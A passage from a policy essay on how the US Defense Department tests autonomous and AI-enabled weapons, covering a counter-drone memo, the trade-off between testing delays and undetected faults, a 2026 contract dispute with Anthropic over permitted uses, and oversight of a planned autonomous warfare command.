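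Hegseth put this view into practice in a memo he signed that month on defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials can give temporary approval if tests point to low or manageable risk, and they must reuse another organisation's test results if these cover the same threat. If they reject a request, they must sign an explanation. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), so some details may have changed.

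Suppose attackers send ten drones a month at a US base. The existing defences stop 60 per cent, and a new system with a learned classifier would stop 80 per cent. Six more months of testing would let 12 extra drones through. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the system has a serious fault, and testing would find it 70 per cent of the time. The tests then have a 7 per cent chance of preventing the harm, so they are worth the delay only if the fault would do as much damage as

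12 / 0.07 ≈ 171

drone hits. A fault that wastes ammunition would not come close to that figure, but one that could bring down an airliner might. The case for speed is therefore strong when the existing defence is poor, attacks are already happening and a crew can switch the new system off.

The case for fielding early is weaker for a missile that DoD stores in peacetime. A six-month delay matters only if war starts during it, but an undiscovered fault matters whenever war starts. Fielding the missile early also produces no evidence while it sits in a warehouse. Even a system in daily use produces useful evidence only if someone records its mistakes and engineers act on them.

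Reusing old results can save time or mislead, depending on the system. A test of a radio's power output in Texas probably applies in Poland, but a test of a classifier that separates drones from birds may not, because the birds may be different. Under the memo, services are not to repeat a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo's effect on learned software therefore depends on whether officials count retraining, or a new location, as a material change.

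Critics reply that weak testing also slows DoD down eventually, because troops won't rely on weapons they distrust. WestExec made much the same argument in 2020. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be "considered the same as operationally effective AI". In 2022 Jane Pinelis, then DoD's chief of AI assurance, said the US military only needed to be "fast enough", and better than its opponents. In September 2026 three Democratic senators wrote that DoD appeared to be putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, also raised concerns about accountability, saying in 2025 that DoD often had too little clarity about "who is responsible for what".

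GAO's findings partly support both sides. GAO found that testing late in a programme does little to speed up development, as reformers complain. It also found that tests are often blamed for delays that began with unrealistic plans, and compared testing to a "canary in the coal mine". Skipping the test in such a programme would deliver the weapon sooner, but with its problems unfixed.

### The dispute with Anthropic

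In early 2026 DoD and Anthropic, Claude's maker, disagreed about who should decide which uses a model is fit for. On 9 January Hegseth told DoD to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to *Arms Control Today*'s *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. DoD then took what *Arms Control Today* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, which it designated a supply-chain risk.

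DoD's position has a sound basis in how it buys weapons. Elected officials and commanders answer for the use of force, and a supplier that can forbid a lawful mission could leave troops without software they trained with. Directive 3000.09 also gives DoD its own procedure for deciding whether an autonomous weapon is ready to field.

However, a use can be lawful in general even if nobody knows how often a particular model would choose the wrong target, so permitting "any lawful use" doesn't establish whether the model is reliable enough. The supplier knows how it trained the model and where it tends to fail, so its refusal to allow a use may be a useful warning. But a ban in a contract doesn't measure reliability either, and Anthropic can't know how Claude would perform inside a weapon it has never seen.

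Both kinds of knowledge are necessary. DoD could publish the error rate that would rule the model out, then test the model in the exact role it has in mind, with help from the supplier. Replacing Claude with a model whose maker accepts every lawful use would remove the contractual obstacle, but DoD would still need the same evidence.

### Who will test for the new command?

The autonomous weapons command that Hegseth announced in September could change who does the testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that DoD wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to choose a commander by 7 January. The memo tasks it with rapidly building uncrewed systems at a scale and cost DoD can sustain.

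A Senate proposal for a similar command would give it authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The House had not adopted the proposal. In the meantime, a task force for autonomous warfare is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment together, according to the same article.

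Combining these jobs would help testers learn quickly from the people who use the drones. It would also put the testers under a commander whose success depends on fielding drones quickly. Britain's review of the Nimrod crash found that people who already believe an aircraft is safe can easily overlook a danger. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the command run the trials while DOT&E approves the plans and sees all the results, as it does for major programmes. DOT&E would need more staff, because the command may buy dozens of types of drone and update their software every few weeks.
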